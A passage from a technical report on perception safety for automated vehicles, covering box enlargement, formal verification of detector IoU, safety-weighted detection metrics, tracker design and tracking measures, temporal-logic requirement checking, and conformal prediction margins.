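Annotations can also be a weak point. Cheng and colleagues checked their argument for enlarging boxes with a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step. The proof failed until they added the premise that the annotators' boxes contain the whole pedestrian. If an annotator's box leaves out an outstretched arm, an enlarged box can cover the annotator's box and still miss the arm.

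### What larger boxes cost

Enlarging a box to guarantee that it covers the object is of little use if the automated car then has no room to drive. Suppose a car 2 m wide is parked beside a 3.5 m lane, half a metre from its edge. Enlarging its box by a factor of 3 adds 2 m on each side, so the box extends 1.5 m into the lane and leaves 2 m free, barely more than the width of a car. A factor of 1.86 leaves about 3.1 m free, and with a factor of 1.22 the box does not reach the lane. In a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, a factor of 3 would block the road.

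Enlarging an image box can also change the apparent distance. Some systems estimate distance from the lower edge of the box, where the object meets the ground. For a child 1.1 m tall, standing 25 m from a camera mounted at a height of 1.5 m, tripling the height of the box lowers this edge enough to make her appear 14 m away. At 50 km/h, the car would brake fully. This error is on the safe side for the child, but a car that made it for everyone near the road would endanger the traffic behind it.

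Much of the enlargement is unnecessary because the factor also applies to boxes that are already large enough. A developer who knows the maximum size of an object can use a fixed margin instead. If the IoU is at least α, the uncovered strip on either side is at most (1 − α) times the true width, because a wider strip would bring the IoU below α. A pedestrian at most 1 m wide therefore needs a margin of 0.5 m on each side at an IoU of 0.5, whereas a factor of 3 adds 1 m on each side to a 1 m box that was already accurate. The fixed margin relies on correct classification, because a lorry reported as a pedestrian would get far too small a margin.

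A detector with more accurate boxes avoids most of these drawbacks. Developers can also learn margins from calibration data and accept a stated risk that a box will not cover its object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) takes this approach for aircraft landing.

### Proving a minimum IoU for altered images

The enlargement theorem requires a guaranteed minimum IoU. Formal verification can provide one for a given image and a stated range of changes to it, such as each pixel becoming brighter or darker by up to a small amount ε. The aim is to prove that the minimum holds for all the altered images, because there are far too many to test one by one.

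*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) calculates a lower bound on IoU in two steps for a network that finds a runway during an aircraft's approach. First, an existing verification tool calculates an interval for each edge of the predicted box. The simplest such tools use interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. The second step finds the lowest IoU of any box whose edges lie within the four intervals.

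The obvious way to do the second step is to divide the smallest possible overlap by the largest possible union. This gives a valid lower bound, but often a very poor one, because it combines extremes that no single predicted box can produce. For example, if the true box is 100 by 50 pixels and each predicted edge is within 5 pixels of its correct position, the smallest overlap is 90 × 40 = 3,600 and the largest predicted box is 110 × 60 = 6,600. Combining them gives a union of 5,000 + 6,600 − 3,600 = 8,000 and an IoU of 0.45.

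Cohen and colleagues instead use the fact that IoU falls whenever one edge moves away from its correct position while the others stay fixed. The lowest IoU therefore occurs with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. In this example the worst is the 90 by 40 box, with an IoU of 0.72, so the exact method proves an IoU of at least 0.5 where the simple method doesn't.

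The difference was also large in their tests, which used 40 synthetic runway images and a small network with three convolutional layers. For pixel noise of up to 0.0004, the exact method proved an IoU of at least 0.5 for 97% of the boxes, compared with 25% for the simple method. Both relied on a tool more precise than plain interval propagation. With plain interval propagation, neither method could prove this for any box. At a noise level of 0.0008, the exact method's share fell to 28%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this noise level is only a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

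These results also don't apply to the whole landing system. The box only marks the region where a second network looks for the corners of the runway. In published results for such a network, the noise level at which every case could still be proved was 20,000 times smaller than for the box, so the second network limits what can be proved for the two together.

### Larger detectors and what remains unproved

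Real detectors are harder to verify because they propose many boxes and calculate each one from a preset reference box. For these detectors, *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) converts the limits on a box's centre and size directly into limits on its corners. It then finds the exact lowest IoU by checking at most 169 combinations of corners. A change to the image can also alter which box has the highest confidence, so the method checks every box that could rank highest.

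This made it possible to verify versions of three detectors, SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. For a YOLOv3 model with 8.7 million parameters and runway images of 128 by 128 pixels, the method proved that the detection stays correct in all 50 test images for brightness changes of up to 0.1. It proved this for 42 images at 0.3 and for 12 at 1.0. The SSD model was less robust. The method proved its detection correct for 40 images at 0.1 and 9 at 0.3, and verification at 0.1 took an average of 12 minutes per image. In one counterexample, a change to the image reduced the IoU of a runway box from 0.89 to 0.11.

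These changes look much larger than those in the earlier study, but the verifier has far fewer possibilities to rule out, because a change in brightness affects all pixels together while noise can alter each pixel separately. Brückner and colleagues also used only images the detector had got right, replaced one type of network layer with another that is easier to verify, and considered only one object per image. A street scene has many objects, and the step that removes duplicate boxes (non-maximum suppression) can delete one pedestrian's box because it overlaps another's.

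Even the annual competition for verification tools uses a detection network much smaller than a real detector. Its YOLO benchmark runs a much reduced network on images of 52 by 52 pixels (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The benchmark tests whether the object stays detected, not how well the box fits.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) verifies full-size YOLO models, including the removal of duplicate detections, but its guarantee is probabilistic. The method runs the detector on 37,000 randomly altered copies of an image. If it then certifies an object, there is 98% confidence that at most 2% of such random changes would make the detector miss the object or place its box too inaccurately. The method certified between 85% and 97% of the detections that survived a million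 random changes, depending on the model and the size of the changes.

Brückner and colleagues object that these certificates are unsound. That is true if one reads them as worst-case guarantees, because they allow failures by design and apply only to the assumed distribution of changes. Random noise in more than a million pixel values tends to average out, so it is a much milder test than the worst pattern of the same strength. The certificates may be useful evidence about sensor noise, but they give no protection against a deliberate attack.

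Another approach changes the detector to make it easier to certify. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of each image and takes the median of each box coordinate. *COMMIT* (2024) uses the same idea to calculate a minimum IoU for three-dimensional boxes from combined camera and lidar data. According to *LipSSD* (2026), the original method needed 2,000 runs for one smoothed detection. At ten frames a second, that is 20,000 runs a second, far too many for a car.

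All of these proofs concern changes to one recorded image whose true box is known. On the road, the next frame differs mostly because of movement, not noise or brightness. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) considers camera movement, but for networks that only classify images. For traffic-sign classifiers, its method could not prove any case in which the camera turns by up to 5° or moves by up to 1 m, partly because many runs exceeded the time limit. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m between two frames, which exceeds that 1 m range.

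### Covering the side that faces the car

Instead of setting a minimum IoU, one can directly require what a planner needs to avoid a collision. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires a three-dimensional box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. The far side of the box may be wrong, because the car cannot hit the far side of the object without hitting the near side first.

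Their later work calls these conditions Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). The test projects both boxes onto the camera image and checks that the predicted one contains the true one. A box that is too far away can still cover the object in the image if it is also too large, so the test also compares the boxes from above. The nearest corner of the predicted box must be at least as close to the car as that of the true box, and the sides that face the car must not cross.

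For boxes that fail, a score between 0 and 1 expresses how badly. It multiplies the share of the object's image that the predicted box covers by an average ratio of true to predicted distance at three corners, where no ratio counts as more than 1. (The formula in the 2026 paper has a maximum where this description requires a minimum, which is probably a misprint.)

For a lorry 10 m long whose rear is 20 m ahead, the IoU seen from above is 9/11, or 0.82, whether the predicted box is a metre too far away or a metre too near. The nearer box has a USC score of 1. The farther one covers 91% of the lorry in the image and has a distance ratio of 0.95, so its score is 0.86.

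A detector could get a perfect USC score by placing every box directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move. Liao and colleagues therefore use the score alongside accuracy measures. Their combined score, NDS-USC, is the average of USC and the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which reflects misses and false alarms as well as box errors.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such scores predict safety by comparing detectors in a closed-loop simulation, in which the car drives according to the detector's output and can crash. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS, 0.81 for USC alone and 0.93 for NDS-USC. USC, which measures coverage, therefore did about as well as NDS, which measures accuracy, and the gain came from combining the two. A correlation across detectors doesn't give the collision rate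 of any one of them, so a developer can use the score to help choose a detector but not to show that it is safe enough.

### Training detectors to cover the near side

The 2026 study also uses a second measure, ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), which gives more weight to the parts of an object closer to the car. The weight of a point is the distance from the car to the object's centre divided by the distance from the car to that point, with the ratio raised to a power of 2 or 4. With a power of 2, covering the near end of a lorry that extends from 15 to 25 m ahead counts 2.8 times as much as covering the far end. Unlike the USC score, EC-IoU also falls when a box is much too large, so developers can use it to train a detector.

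Two camera detectors, PGD and PETR, improved slightly with this training. PGD's NDS-USC rose from 64.2 to 65.4, and PETR's rose from 64.1 to 64.8. PGD's mAP also rose, from 46.9 to 47.6, so better coverage of the near side did not reduce ordinary accuracy. In an example from PETR, the boxes moved closer to the car, as intended.

The measure was more revealing for cooperative perception, in which a car also receives data from sensors at the roadside. Liao and colleagues evaluated a detector at a junction near Munich, counting only objects relevant to the car. They calculated mAP twice, once with ordinary IoU as the matching rule and once with EC-IoU:

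| Sensors | IoU, car alone | IoU, with roadside | EC-IoU, car alone | EC-IoU, with roadside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.6 | 54.1 | 31.0 | 43.3 |
| Lidar | 57.0 | 67.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Both | 61.9 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 68.4 |

In the lidar-only setup, adding roadside data improved the ordinary score by 10.5 points but the EC-IoU score by just 0.7. The roadside sensors helped the system find objects, but it tended to place them slightly too far from the car, which a developer would not have noticed from the ordinary score alone.

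The study also estimates that automated cars would reduce collisions at a junction from 10.95 to 5.48 a year, and that roadside data would reduce them to 2.67. These estimates deserve little weight because they rest on assumptions. The study assumes the first reduction, of 50%, and derives the second from an assumed correlation between detection scores and collisions, combined with the random variation expected in a yearly count. By the same formula, roadside data would prevent 51% of the remaining collisions at this junction but only 36% at one with twice the traffic, a difference that has nothing to do with perception.

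The last test used SparseDrive, an end-to-end system in which one network is trained to detect objects and plan the car's path together. Adding EC-IoU to its training reduced the collision rate from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The safer boxes evidently led to safer plans, even though the general detection score fell by about one point and the planned paths were marginally farther from the human driver's.

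However, these collisions are overlaps between planned paths and the recorded positions of other road users in nuScenes. The car never drives the planned path, so nobody reacts to it, and small errors can't build up as they would on the road. The 30% reduction is encouraging but weaker evidence than a reduction in closed-loop driving would be.

Boxes that meet the USC conditions in every frame can still mislead the planner about movement, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. If the box for a stationary car ahead is a metre too near in one frame and exactly right in the next, a tenth of a second later, both boxes are safe by the USC conditions. But a tracker that calculated velocity from these two boxes alone would report that the car was driving away at 36 km/h.

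## Tracking the object after it has been detected

Trackers avoid velocity errors of this kind by combining evidence from many frames, which also lets them keep a pedestrian on the planner's list when the detector misses her. But a track can drift away from its object, continue after the object has gone, or switch to a different object.

### One tracking cycle

*aUToTrack* (Burnett, Samavi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple tracker that a University of Toronto team built for its self-driving car. For each object, the tracker stores an estimated position and velocity, the size of the object's box in the camera image, and the uncertainty of these values. It repeats the same steps in every frame.

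Suppose a pedestrian is 3.00 m from the path of an automated car and walking towards that path at 1.5 m/s. The tracker first predicts her next position by assuming constant velocity, which puts her 2.85 m from the path a tenth of a second later. This prediction is less certain than the previous estimate because she might speed up or turn.

The next step is association, which means deciding which new detection belongs to which track. Burnett and colleagues' tracker considers only detections within a certain distance, called the gate, of a track's predicted position. For pedestrians the gate is 0.6 m, the farthest someone running at 6 m/s can move in one frame. The tracker goes through its tracks one at a time and assigns each one the nearest detection inside its gate.

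This method is fast but can make avoidable mistakes. Suppose the tracker predicts two pedestrians at 1.0 m and 1.5 m along a kerb, and the detector reports people at 0.6 m and 1.3 m. The first track takes the detection at 1.3 m because it is slightly closer. The other detection is 0.9 m from the second track and outside its gate, so the second track goes unmatched. Many trackers instead use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance and would match both tracks correctly in this example.

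In the update step, the tracker combines prediction and detection. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which moves the predicted position towards the detected one by the fraction

K = P/(P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the detection. If the detector reports the walking pedestrian at 2.75 m and both variances are equal, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 2.80 m. The filter also corrects the velocity, since someone who keeps turning up ahead of the prediction must be walking faster than estimated. In this example, the estimate stays close to 1.5 m/s.

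Now the detector misses her for four frames. The tracker has no detection to update with, so it coasts, meaning it keeps the prediction as its estimate and predicts again from there. If the misses continue, it eventually deletes the track. The table compares two deletion rules, assuming a new track needs two detections in a row for confirmation.

| Frame | Detector | Deletion at the third miss | Deletion at the ninth miss |
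|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | detection | track 7 at 2.80 m | track 7 at 2.80 m |
| 22 | miss | track 7 coasts to 2.65 m | track 7 coasts to 2.65 m |
| 23 | miss | track 7 coasts to 2.50 m | track 7 coasts to 2.50 m |
| 24 | miss | track 7 deleted | track 7 coasts to 2.35 m |
| 25 | miss | no track | track 7 coasts to 2.20 m |
| 26 | detection at 2.10 m | track 8 starts, unconfirmed | track 7 updated to about 2.10 m |
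| 27 | detection at 1.95 m | track 8 confirmed | track 7 at 1.95 m |

With the shorter rule, the pedestrian is missing from the planner's list in frames 24 to 26. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m. When she returns to the list, the tracker no longer has an estimate of her velocity. If each detected position has a typical error of 10 cm, a velocity calculated from two successive positions has a typical error of 1.4 m/s, which is almost as much as her walking speed. With the longer rule, she stays on the list throughout. Burnett and colleagues delete a confirmed track at the fifth consecutive miss, so their tracker would have kept her, but only just.

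### How long to keep a missing object

If the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, three misses in a row occur on average once every 1,110 frames, or about every two minutes. Five in a row occur about every three hours, and nine in a row every three and a half years. As with first detections, these figures are far too optimistic for objects that are hard to detect. If the detector misses a pedestrian in half the frames, nine misses in a row occur about every 100 seconds. If it misses the pedestrian in 90% of frames, nine in a row occur after less than two seconds on average.

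Keeping tracks longer can make the car brake when nobody is in its way, because a track can keep moving after it has lost its object. Suppose the pedestrian turns round and disappears behind a parked van. If the tracker deletes her track at the ninth miss, the track continues for eight more frames and moves 1.2 m closer to the car's path. With deletion at the third miss, it moves only 0.3 m. A false alarm that lasted long enough to be confirmed also stays on the list longer.

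The tracker may also fail to match an object to its existing track when it is detected again. If the pedestrian stops walking just after frame 21, she is still at 2.80 m in frame 26, but the tracker predicts 2.05 m. The 0.75 m difference exceeds the 0.6 m gate, so her detection starts a second track while the old one coasts into the road. To prevent this, the gate has to grow with the time since the last detection. After five frames, a person running at 6 m/s could be 3 m away, but a gate that large will often contain other people.

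### Why misses at birth are more dangerous

The child who runs out 25 m ahead of the car has a frame limit of five. If the detector misses her in her first four frames, the planner has no information about her and almost all of the limit is used up. Four misses after her track is confirmed use up none of it, provided the track survives and its prediction is roughly right, because the planner can keep braking for her predicted position.

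This protection depends on the deletion rule. Suppose the car is braking for her and has slowed to 36 km/h when the tracker deletes her track. If the planner then releases the brakes for three frames, the car needs 3 m more to stop. If it would otherwise have stopped 10 cm short of her, it hits her at 23 km/h.

The protection also starts only once a track is confirmed. In Burnett and colleagues' tracker, each new track goes through a trial period in which a single miss deletes it. If confirmation takes two detections in a row, a miss in the child's first frame delays confirmation by one frame, and a miss in her second frame delays it by two because the tracker has to start again. A safety case can allow for, say, eight misses in a row on a confirmed track, but not on a new object.

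### Wrong velocities and swapped identities

During coasting, a velocity error produces a growing position error. To measure such errors, Burnett and colleagues fixed a GPS antenna to a pedestrian's head and recorded 50 short sequences. The tracker's typical velocity error was 0.18 m/s when the pedestrian crossed in a straight line and 0.59 m/s when they zigzagged. Over eight coasted frames, these errors add 14 cm and 47 cm to the position error.

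The team attributes the larger error mainly to lag. Giving more weight to the filter's predictions smooths the velocity estimates but slows its response to a change of direction. Giving more weight to new detections speeds up the response but lets through more of their noise, so the team tuned its filter as a compromise. The velocity error was at most 0.32 m/s up to 30 m away but rose to 0.55 m/s at 35 m, partly because fewer lidar points fall on a distant person.

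A change of direction during a gap is worse, because the tracker has no detections to correct it. Suppose a woman walking along the kerb at 1.5 m/s turns into the road just as a tree hides her. After eight missed frames, she is 1.2 m into the road, while her track has continued 1.2 m along the pavement. The planner can guard against this by leaving room for every position she could have reached, not just the predicted one.

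Swapped identities can cause the same kind of error even when no detections are missed, as with the two crossing cyclists whose tracks exchanged velocities. Burnett and colleagues' tracker was prone to swaps because it compared only objects' positions, not their appearance. On KITTI's test data for cars, it changed identities 1,025 times, compared with 121 times for a competing tracker with a slightly lower overall score.

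### What the tracking measures reveal

The overall score in that comparison was multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA). 4DVLab's *Tracking Task*, the rules of a lidar tracking benchmark, gives the usual formula:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches)/true boxes

An identity switch occurs when a real object is matched to a track with a different identity from the last track matched to it. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) points out that MOTA gives far more weight to detection than to association. MOTA counts a switch only in the frame where it happens, however long the wrong identity lasts. It can also fail to penalise a track that jumps from a pedestrian who has left view to a cyclist who has just arrived, because the cyclist had no earlier identity to switch from. The tracker may still give the cyclist the pedestrian's velocity.

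IDF1 compares whole tracks. It pairs each true object with at most one track so that as many frames as possible agree. With IDTP for the boxes that agree under this pairing, and IDFP and IDFN for the remaining reported and true boxes,

IDF1 = 2·IDTP/(2·IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDF1 reveals long-lasting identity errors, but according to Luiten and colleagues, a tracker with better detection can get a lower score.

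Luiten and colleagues designed higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) to balance detection and association. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022), a review of trackers, gives the formula for one IoU minimum:

HOTA = √(ΣA(c)/(TP + FN + FP))

TP, FN and FP are the numbers of matches, misses and false alarms. The sum covers every match c, and A(c) measures how well the track and the true object in that match agree over the whole recording. A(c) is the number of frames in which the two are matched to each other, divided by the number in which either is present. A frame in which both are present but not matched to each other counts twice in the divisor. The final score is the average over 19 IoU thresholds, so it also reflects how accurately the boxes fit. In a user study, HOTA agreed better with people's judgements of tracking quality than MOTA or IDF1 did.

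Longest gap duration, a measure from nuScenes, is the longest time an object goes without a track, averaged over all objects. If an object is never tracked, its gap is the full time it is in view.

An invented example shows how these measures differ. Ten pedestrians are each in view for 100 frames, or ten seconds. There are no false alarms, and every reported box fits perfectly. Tracker A loses each pedestrian in two separate frames. Tracker B loses only one pedestrian, but for 20 frames in a row. Tracker C loses nobody but swaps two pedestrians' identities halfway through.

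| Measure | Tracker A | Tracker B | Tracker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| IDF1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| HOTA | 98.0% | 98.2% | 93.1% |
| Longest gap, average | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0 s |
| Longest gap, worst pedestrian | 0.1 s | 2.0 s | 0 s |

Tracker B is the most dangerous in traffic if its gap comes at the wrong time, because a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m during the two-second gap. Yet it has the same MOTA and IDF1 scores as tracker A and a slightly higher HOTA score. Its average longest gap is only 0.2 s, compared with 0.1 s for tracker A, so a safety test also needs the worst value. Tracker C has the highest MOTA score, but its identity swap lowers its IDF1 and HOTA scores. None of these measures accounts for velocity.

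Benchmarks have changed their rules to reflect such problems. In February 2021, KITTI made HOTA its main tracking measure, according to cvlibs, the benchmark's website. It also began to count an identity switch when a track resumes after a gap with a new ID number. A tracker that deletes people's tracks too early therefore scores worse than it did under the old rules.

### Recent results

Identity switches are still common in systems that use one network to detect, track and plan. Wizwand's *Multi-Object Tracking on nuScenes v1.0-trainval (val)*, a collection of benchmark results, includes three such systems, all of which use only cameras. The figures date from March 2025:

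| System | AMOTA | Recall | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 39.1% | 50.9% | 853 |
| SparseDrive | 38.6% | 49.9% | 886 |
| UniAD | 35.9% | 46.7% | 906 |

AMOTA adapts MOTA to trackers that output confidence scores by averaging it over different levels of recall. The validation data has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, so even MomAD switched identities almost six times per scene. The switch counts probably understate the problem, because recall was about 50% and an object without a track cannot switch identity.

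The best trackers score much higher. In 2026, Wizwand's *SOTA 3D Multi-Object Tracking benchmarks and papers with code* lists an AMOTA of 77.1% for Fusion-Poly on the same data, and a HOTA of 83% for Offline-Poly on KITTI. As its name suggests, Offline-Poly processes finished recordings. It can therefore fill gaps using later frames, which a moving car does not yet have, so its score is weak evidence of how well a car can track objects on the road.

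### Turning a requirement into a formula

A developer can also specify directly what a tracker must do over several frames, and have a computer search recordings for violations. For example, a rule might require a confirmed pedestrian to keep the same identity and class for the next five frames unless she leaves view. Temporal logic can express this rule precisely enough for a computer to check it.

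Temporal logic combines statements about single frames, such as "track 4 is a pedestrian", with operators that refer to time. "Next" requires a statement to hold in the following frame. "Always" requires it to hold in every frame from now on, and "eventually" requires it to hold in at least one of them. "A until B" requires B to become true at some point and A to hold in every frame until then.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds two features for perception software, which Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent document, sets out. It can refer to every object in a frame, however many there are. It can also store a frame number under a name such as x, so that a formula can compare an object now with the same object later. The rule becomes

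□ ∀id@x. [Conf(x, id) ∧ C(x, id) = Ped → □ y. (x < y ≤ x + 5 → C(y, id) = Ped ∨ Left(x, y, id))]

The symbol □ means "always", ∀ "for every", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then". The formula means that if any track in any frame x is confirmed and its class is pedestrian, then each of the next five frames y must contain a pedestrian track with the same identity, unless the track has left view.

Left(x, y, id) means that the tracked object left view, and it is true if the track's box touched the edge of the image in any frame from x up to the one before y. The formula detects a lost identity because a class statement about a track that no longer exists counts as false.

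This invented recording has three confirmed tracks at the start:

| Frame | Track 4 | Track 5 | Track 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 2 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 3 | pedestrian | pedestrian, at the edge | pedestrian |
| 4 | cyclist | gone | gone |
| 5 | pedestrian | gone | gone; track 9, a pedestrian, appears in the same place |
| 6 | pedestrian | gone | gone; track 9 continues |

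The computer starts from frame 1 and checks frames 2 to 6. Track 4 breaks the rule in frame 4 because its class changes. Track 5 disappears in frame 4 but satisfies the rule because it touched the edge in frame 3. Track 6 breaks the rule because it disappears in the middle of the image. The pedestrian returns, but with a new identity, track 9. The formula is false for this recording because a single violation is enough to make it false.

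The verdict on track 6 may be unfair. If the pedestrian walked behind a van, deleting her track may have been reasonable. Writing the formula forces the developer to decide whether to add an exception for hidden objects or require the tracker to keep their tracks.

TQTL can also compute the margin by which a recording satisfies or violates a rule. If a cyclist's class probability must stay above 0.6 and its lowest value is 0.65, the margin is 0.05. For a rule about all objects, the result is the smallest margin of any object, so good tracks do not offset a bad one.

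### Rules applied to real recordings

*Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* (Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh, 2021) gives an example from KITTI in which a detector that reports a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must still report that object as a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in the next five frames. The detector SqueezeDet broke this rule by reporting no cyclist in frames 84 and 85.

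They then relaxed the rule to accept a pedestrian reported within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. According to Arizona State University's document, the recording satisfied the relaxed rule, so the detector had changed the cyclist's class without losing the object. Comparing results under the strict and relaxed rules can show whether a detector misclassified an object or lost it, but relying on the relaxed rule alone is safe only if the planner treats cyclists and pedestrians alike.

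*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues) used TQTL to compare SqueezeDet with YOLO on driving videos. According to a 2019 report by USC Viterbi, the engineering school of several of the researchers, the most common violations came from missed and misclassified objects. Detections of objects that did not exist were also common. In one example, a cyclist seen from behind was misclassified as a pedestrian because the bicycle's tyre looked like a thin vertical line.

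TQTL has no general way to describe how regions overlap. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* therefore introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which adds operations on areas and volumes. An STPL formula can require that a box overlap its earlier position, or that an object vanish in the middle of an image only if another object hides it.

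The researchers used this last rule to check KITTI's own annotations and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and found three frames in which a car's "largely occluded" label did not fit the others. Testers often use occlusion labels to decide which misses count, so such errors can distort the scores of every tracker tested on the data.

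Both logics generally rely on correct identities, but a six-frame example in the STPL paper almost certainly contains an identity error. Between the first two frames, 0.04 s apart, the box of pedestrian 3 jumps 355 pixels to the right, almost exactly to where pedestrian 4 had been. The paper nevertheless uses the jump as an example of a pedestrian who moved to the right, and the recording satisfies a rule that requires such a movement. A developer should therefore check that identities are plausible before relying on rules that use them.

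### Checking the rules while driving

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that checks such rules as frames arrive, storing only as many past and future frames as each rule needs. The final verdict on a rule about the next five frames therefore comes five frames late, although a violation may be clear sooner.

The team connected PerceMon to a driving simulator, a YOLO detector and a tracker. In one scene, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In another, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps out. PerceMon checked two rules:

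- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is well inside the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a confidence above 0.7.
- The box of each object must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30% of its area.

Both rules can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If a child steps out from behind a car and the detector finds her at once with high confidence, the detection breaks the confidence rule because she was not in the previous frame. The rule would raise the same alarm if the detector had missed her for a second, so the alarm does not show whether the detection was prompt or late.

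The overlap rule can fail when the car turns. With the camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 25 m away is about 24 pixels wide. At ten frames a second, a turn of 20° per second shifts the image by about 35 pixels between frames. The pedestrian's boxes in consecutive frames then do not overlap at all, even if the tracking is perfect. Using the rule in turns requires a higher frame rate or a correction for the car's own movement.

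The printed formula for the overlap rule has the opposite problem. It requires the previous frame to contain some object for which the statement "if this is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Any different object satisfies that statement automatically, so the formula holds whenever the previous frame contains another object, however far the first one has jumped. The condition should be "this is the same object and the boxes overlap". Such mistakes are easy to make, and the STPL paper acknowledges that its formulas are complex even for experts. Developers should test each formula on recordings they know to be faulty.

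PerceMon took about 0.007 ms per frame with two objects and 0.5 to 0.6 ms with ten, well under 1% of the time between frames, so it can be fast enough in simple scenes. But going from five objects to ten made the checks roughly 30 to 40 times slower. If that growth continued, 40 objects would take around half a second or more per frame, which is too slow for a busy street. The paper reports only computing times, not how many violations PerceMon found or how many were genuine, so it doesn't show how useful the alarms are.

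STPL's checks on finished recordings vary much more in how long they take. On a laptop, with 200 frames and up to 24 objects per frame, checking a simple rule that objects must stay within a given area took 0.008 s. The rule about hidden objects took 47 s, and a rule comparing each object's boxes over time took 64 s, both longer than the recording itself, which would last 20 s at ten frames a second. The rule about hidden objects compares three objects at a time, and doubling the number of objects from 20 to 40 made the check take about eight times as long.

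### Rules that need ground truth

Most of these rules compare a system's output with itself, so nobody has to annotate the recordings. This makes it possible to check far more driving than people could label, and even to check a car in use. Other requirements refer to what was really on the road:

| Requirement | Needs ground truth? | What the check compares |
|---|---|---|
| The class stays the same | no | classes reported for one track |
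| The box does not jump | no | successive boxes of one track |
| The velocity fits the movement | no | reported velocity and successive positions |
| The class is correct | yes | reported and true class |
| The identity is correct | yes | the track and the person it follows |
| The velocity is correct | yes | reported and measured velocity |
| Detection comes within the frame limit | yes | first report and true birth |

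A tracker's output can be steady and still wrong. If a tracker labels a road worker as a traffic cone in every frame, its output satisfies any rule that requires a stable class. A tracker can also swap the identities of two people walking close together without a visible jump in either box. If the detector never reports a child, there is no track for the rules to check.

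## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

With enough annotated recordings, a developer can say how often a detector's output will be right on new objects. The usual method is conformal prediction. The developer runs the finished detector on annotated data not used in its training, called calibration data, and measures the errors. Software then widens every future output by a margin that would have covered a chosen share of those errors.

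The method works with any detector and any distribution of errors. But unlike enlarging boxes for the worst case, it allows a stated share of failures, and the developer cannot choose which objects they affect.

### A margin for one edge of a box

Take the right edge of the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians. For each of 99 pedestrians in the calibration data, the developer measures how many pixels the true edge lies outside the predicted one. A negative number means that the box extended too far. These are some of the errors, invented and sorted by size:

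| Rank | 1 | 50 | 89 | 90 | 91 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (pixels) | −6 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 31 |

For a 90% target, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, which is 9 pixels, and moves the right edge of every future box outwards by that amount. The next pedestrian's error brings the list to 100. If all 100 errors come from the same source in no particular order, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The margin is large enough if that rank is at most 90, which has a probability of 90%.

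In general, with n calibration errors and an allowed failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If k is larger than n, no finite margin is enough. With 99 errors, the strictest possible target is 99%, and the margin is then the largest error, 31 pixels. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 errors.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so the margin from any one set may cover fewer pedestrians. With 99 errors, about one set in 100 produces a margin that covers less than 82% of future pedestrians. The target also doesn't limit how far errors can exceed the margin. A pedestrian who isn't covered may extend a single pixel beyond the box or have half her body outside it.

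### Whole boxes and sets of classes

A box has four edges, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. To cover the whole box 90% of the time, the developer can therefore allow each edge a failure rate of 2.5%, which means using the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. Alternatively, the developer can score each calibration box by its largest edge error and use the 90th smallest score as the margin for all four edges, without splitting the 10% failure rate among them.

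For classification, the software reports a set of classes instead of a single class. The error score can be 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true class. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.8, the software reports every class with a probability of at least 0.2. For an object with probabilities of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.30 for cyclist and 0.15 for cone, the planner has to allow for a pedestrian or a cyclist but can rule out a cone.

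Conformal prediction sets are useful only if they are small. Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023), in *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, tested strong classifiers on ImageNet, a large image collection, and found that the method failed to deliver the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. They trace this to a link with top-k accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the k classes the model rates most probable. If the true class often ranks low, a set that nearly always contains it must be large.

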